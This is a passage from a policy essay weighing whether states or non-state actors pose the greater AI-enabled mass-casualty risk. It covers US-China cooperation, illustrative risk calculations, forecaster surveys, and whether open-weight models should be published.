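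Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, though far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if companies do it well, and that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks in the meantime. All three proposals therefore allow for a delay of some months, but only Hendrycks and colleagues would build a system to track chips worldwide to extend it.

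### What Washington and Beijing could do together

Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so any delay depends on both countries. Chan argues for cooperation in a collection from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Chan has three proposals. The two countries could agree on what their models must refuse to do in areas such as biology and hacking, so that a terrorist refused by one country's models cannot switch to the other's. They could exchange information about people who try to misuse models, including their requests and likely aims. They could also set up a hotline, in case a terrorist group disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other's government.

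The hotline looks easiest, because it commits neither side to anything until there is a crisis. Sharing information is harder, because some of the hackers American companies have banned worked for the Chinese state, and Beijing might describe dissidents as dangerous users. The two governments would probably have to start with a category that both understand the same way, such as attempts to make a biological weapon.

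Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, sets three conditions for cooperation that fit this cautious approach. Cooperation should deal with specific dangers and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small steps, such as similar safeguards in both countries and joint exercises, so that officials build trust through practice. It should leave countries free to develop AI for ordinary purposes, and help poorer ones protect themselves instead of excluding them from the technology. The last condition could conflict with a ban on publishing the most capable models, since many poorer countries rely on open weights. A ban limited to models with dangerous biological capabilities would conflict much less.

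Zheng Lefeng considers cooperation between the United States and China necessary but not sufficient, because terrorists would look for whichever country had the weakest rules. Zheng wants the two governments to agree on red lines and then promote them through the United Nations. The precedent is their 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was largely symbolic but showed that rivals can agree on something.

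Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, is less hopeful. Laboratories and computers are harder to find than nuclear plants, and governments have never agreed on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons. He doubts that such measures can succeed unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and suggests that China and Taiwan would first have to settle their dispute.

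During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that they had proposed the channel a few days earlier to flag incidents that threaten national security. In China's official account of the meeting, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The talks were also meant to cover methods for testing models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

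Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement restrains states but not terrorists. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, on the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. A lead may help those companies repair software, but it does not stop criminals from using Chinese models they have already downloaded.

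The two governments have announced no joint measure aimed at non-state actors. The incident channel is the closest thing to Chan's hotline, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. They could make it useful against terrorists by agreeing that an "incident" includes a serious attempt to get a model's help with a biological weapon, even if the attempt fails. Trump and Xi could discuss this when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

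## Whether states or non-state actors are the greater source of mass-casualty harm

The United States has put far more effort into keeping AI chips from China than into keeping dangerous models from terrorists. That makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival. If the aim is to prevent mass-casualty harm, the right priority depends on whether states or non-state actors are more likely to cause it, and on how much keeping dangerous AI from each group would reduce it.

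American officials have misjudged in both directions whether states or non-state actors pose the greater threat. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, key members of the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda, which killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The administration then invaded Iraq in 2003, partly because it feared Iraq would arm terrorists, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

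### The case for putting non-state actors first

A new AI capability makes the most difference to actors who could not already cause mass casualties. The United States and Russia each have thousands of nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union prepared smallpox for use in war decades ago. AI advice on growing a virus adds little to what such governments can do, but it might give a small group the knowledge it lacks.

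Governments also have more to lose. A government that released a contagious virus would endanger its own population and could expect retaliation if others traced the virus back to it. Some individuals don't care about either risk. No threat of punishment could have deterred Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, who in March 2015 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a French mountainside, killing himself and 149 other people.

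There are only about 200 governments, but more than a billion people use AI. Even if almost none of them would attempt mass murder, the few who would could add up to a large risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year one in a million people with access to a capable model tries to start an epidemic with its help, and that one in a thousand of these attempts succeeds. Each person then has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an epidemic in a given year. If N people have access for t years, the chance of at least one epidemic is

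1 − e^(−N × t / 1,000,000,000)

| People with access | Expected epidemics a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001% |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 | Over 99.9% |

For comparison, if each of the nine nuclear-armed governments had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an equally large disaster, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 9 per cent. Under these assumptions, non-state actors become the greater danger once just under 10 million people have access.

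The result depends entirely on inputs that nobody knows even roughly. If one attempt in a million succeeded instead of one in a thousand, a billion users would produce only a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic in ten years. The table also treats every extra user as being as dangerous as the average one. The people best able to build a weapon, such as trained biologists, are probably among the first to use a new model, so the next hundred million casual users should add less risk than the table shows.

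Skilled biologists have been around for decades and none is known to have deliberately started an epidemic, but this record does not rule out frequent epidemics if many more people gained the skill. Suppose 30,000 people have had the necessary skill for 20 years, which makes 600,000 person-years without a deliberate epidemic. By a standard statistical rule, that record rules out (with 95 per cent confidence) only a yearly chance per person above 3/600,000, or one in 200,000. If 10 million newcomers each had a chance ten times lower than that limit, they would still cause five epidemics a year on average. Unlike today's biologists, the newcomers would not have spent years being observed by colleagues and employers, but they would also be less likely to finish a difficult project.

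### The case for putting states first

Governments have killed far more people with nuclear and chemical weapons than terrorists have. American atomic bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. In 1988 Iraq killed several thousand Kurds, most of them civilians, with chemical weapons in the town of Halabja. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed about twenty people in its sarin attacks.

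State programmes are also larger and more competent than those of non-state actors. The Soviet biological programme, for example, exceeded Aum's in both respects. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes today. AI may help the trained staff of such programmes more than it helps novices, which is a serious objection to the claim that AI adds little to what states can do.

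States can cause mass deaths by accident too. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union. It was so similar to old samples that many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed about 700,000 people. Keeping AI from terrorists would not help prevent a similar accident.

Deterrence can also fail. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, includes interviews with national security experts who worry that AI will leave leaders less time for decisions and make the losses from war seem smaller. Someone in Petrov's position might then have too little time to recognize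 a false alarm.

Pruet and colleagues also describe how AI could upset the nuclear balance. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. If AI made research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030, navies would have sensors by 2040 that they would otherwise have expected around 2130. A country whose submarines had become easy to find might feel forced to use its missiles before it lost them. The tenfold figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, and real progress might be slower because engineers have to build sensors and test them at sea.

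A nuclear war could kill so many people that even a small change in its probability would matter. Researchers led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though critics think they overstated how much the smoke would cool the climate. Even at one billion deaths, raising the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points a year would add a million expected deaths a year. By comparison, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year.

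### How often terrorists have tried to kill on that scale

Few terrorists have tried to kill large numbers of people, and fewer have come close. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile from news reports, lists 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, which killed nine people and injured about 800. Most of the injured were poisoned in Oregon in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to make voters too ill to vote in a local election. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff and learned the truth a year later, so the database may be missing other attacks that nobody recognised. It also leaves out plots that never got as far as an attack.

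Terrorists have good reasons to keep using familiar weapons. Experiments with new ones cost money, attract attention from intelligence services and embarrass a group if they fail. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Most groups have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. A group can also lose skills it has. Broekaert and Clarke report that Islamic State's car bombs became less deadly towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died.

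This record shows what groups attempted with the means they had, and they might attempt other things with better means. A commander may have no interest in a virus only because nobody in the group could make it. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports analysts' view that the jihadist movement can no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but that advanced technology now creates equally dangerous threats.

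So far there is little sign that AI has changed what jihadists want. In June 2025 Islamic State's Afghan branch claimed in a magazine that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the claim as a mistake. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's understanding of AI shallow. One of its suggestions was to ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest clothing. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but likelier ones only moderately worse.

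Some analysts think the debate concentrates too much on exotic weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Boko Haram's use of chatbots supports this view, as does a case that CSIS cites. Indian investigators said the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. Better safeguards against such help could save many lives. But conventional attacks very rarely kill a thousand people at once, so they should count for less when the aim is to prevent mass-casualty harm.

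### What forecasters expect

The most relevant forecast for biology comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments also required DNA companies to screen their orders and developers kept their models closed and well safeguarded.

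An annual risk of 1.5 per cent amounts to a 14 per cent chance of such an epidemic over ten years, and an annual risk of 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. These figures are opinions about an event so rare that nobody has a track record of predicting it. They also do not separate states from non-state actors, since a human-caused epidemic could start in a government laboratory. Still, the experts thought that measures aimed largely at non-state actors would remove most of the extra risk. One of those measures, keeping capable models closed, has become harder now that Chinese companies release theirs openly.

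*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a wider range of dangers. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public. Experts gave even odds that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a rough chance of 31 per cent by that date.

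Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. They ranked deliberate weaponisation lower, alongside transport accidents. This favours the view that terrorists are not the main problem, but the threshold is so far below mass-casualty harm that a single train crash could meet it. The survey also covered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid.

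*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, tries to predict how terrorists would use AI to carry out a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. It was co-written by Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

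Stephen Casper, another co-author, explained the work to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A "major" event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. The NotPetya malware, which cost its victims more than $10 billion, would have qualified on damage alone if terrorists had launched it with AI. Casper expects the attackers in a very large incident to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

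That prediction is plausible but may be hard to prove wrong, because after an attack with a closed model, almost everyone would say that its safeguards had been poor. Testing it would require the developers to agree beforehand on what counts as a good safeguard, for example a minimum number of hours for which expert testers fail to get past it. The prediction does usefully imply that the attackers will depend on a model that someone else trained. But the Belfer study covers only terrorism, so it cannot show whether states are more dangerous.

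### Biological, cyber and military uses

The larger danger is not always the better target for denial. What matters is

deaths prevented = expected deaths × share that denial prevents

Suppose wars between states cause a million expected deaths a year and chip controls prevent 1 per cent of them, saving 10,000 lives. If epidemics started by non-state actors cause only 100,000 expected deaths a year but controls prevent 30 per cent of them, that saves 30,000. Chip controls could even increase expected deaths from war, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind might decide to attack while it still can.

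Denying AI capabilities to non-state actors probably does the most good in biology. Outsiders can withhold very little from a major power, but a novice or small group usually depends on companies for both an AI model and DNA. Experts surveyed on AI tend to see the danger as unlikely but severe, and one quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thinks specialised biology models could pose "massive" risks as they advance. Preventing government accidents and secret weapons programmes also matters, but it calls for safer laboratories and inspections rather than withholding AI.

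Hacking has so far caused much more financial damage than death. In 2024 ransomware disrupted a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said the delays had contributed to a patient's death. Criminals usually want to be paid, so they have little reason to kill thousands of people. A state at war might have such a reason. Russian hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and in 2024 American officials warned that Chinese state hackers had hidden in networks that run American power, water and transport systems.

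AI may narrow this difference in skill between states and criminals. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes October 2026, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that people were responding as they should. Repairing software protects hospitals and power stations from both criminals and foreign governments, so it seems a better way to spend money against hacking than trying to deny models to either group.

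The danger from military uses of AI comes mainly from states, because a group with no navy or missiles has little use for an AI system that locates submarines or plans thousands of missile strikes. Drones are a partial exception. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They find that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones to such groups so far.

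CSIS warns that terrorists could combine AI with drones to attack sites that hold chemical, biological or nuclear material. Such an attack might cause mass deaths without anyone making a weapon from the material. The accidental gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people. Since cheap drones are already widely sold, protecting these sites would probably achieve more than restricting the AI.

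Denying chips to a rival state can reduce how many it has, but it cannot make a frightened nuclear power act cautiously. Reliable communication between states and agreed limits on what AI may control more directly address the danger from the military uses of AI most likely to cause mass deaths.

### Do governments have to choose?

The two sources of harm are linked, because a state can supply non-state actors by publishing, losing or selling what it has. Chinese companies published Kimi K3 with their government's approval, the NSA lost EternalBlue, and A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges made from stolen designs. In the illustrative table, publishing a model's weights could raise the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 million and the ten-year chance of an epidemic from almost nothing to 63 per cent. How a state handles its own models may therefore affect terrorism more than any of its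 counterterrorism measures do.

Publishing model weights also helps states compete with each other. According to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States. A government that benefits this way is unlikely to stop publishing because of a danger it regards as mainly other countries' problem.

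Wars link the two sources of harm as well. Kempkey and colleagues argue that small wars give armed groups practical experience and can draw in great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They judge whether such wars make catastrophe more or less likely, but not by how much. In an extreme example from June 1914, a young Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, killed two people, including the heir to the Austrian throne, and within weeks the great powers of Europe were fighting a war in which governments killed millions. An AI-enabled attack that looked like the work of a rival state could have a similar effect, even if the attack itself killed few people.

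Several measures reduce the danger from both states and non-state actors, including better security for model weights, software patches, vaccines and stockpiles of masks. A government that spends on these has little need to decide which source of harm is greater.

Governments have to choose between guarding against states and guarding against non-state actors when they bargain. Only the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing models that could guide a novice through making a virus, and it might ask for something in return, such as permission for those companies to rent more American chips. Someone who mainly fears an engineered epidemic should be willing to accept that trade, but someone who mainly fears a Chinese military advantage would want to refuse, because extra chips would let China run more copies of its models for any purpose. A limited trade would make sense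 if the extra chips were too few to matter much militarily and American testers could examine Chinese models before publication. Without such tests, the United States would give up some of its lead for a promise it could check only after the weights were public.
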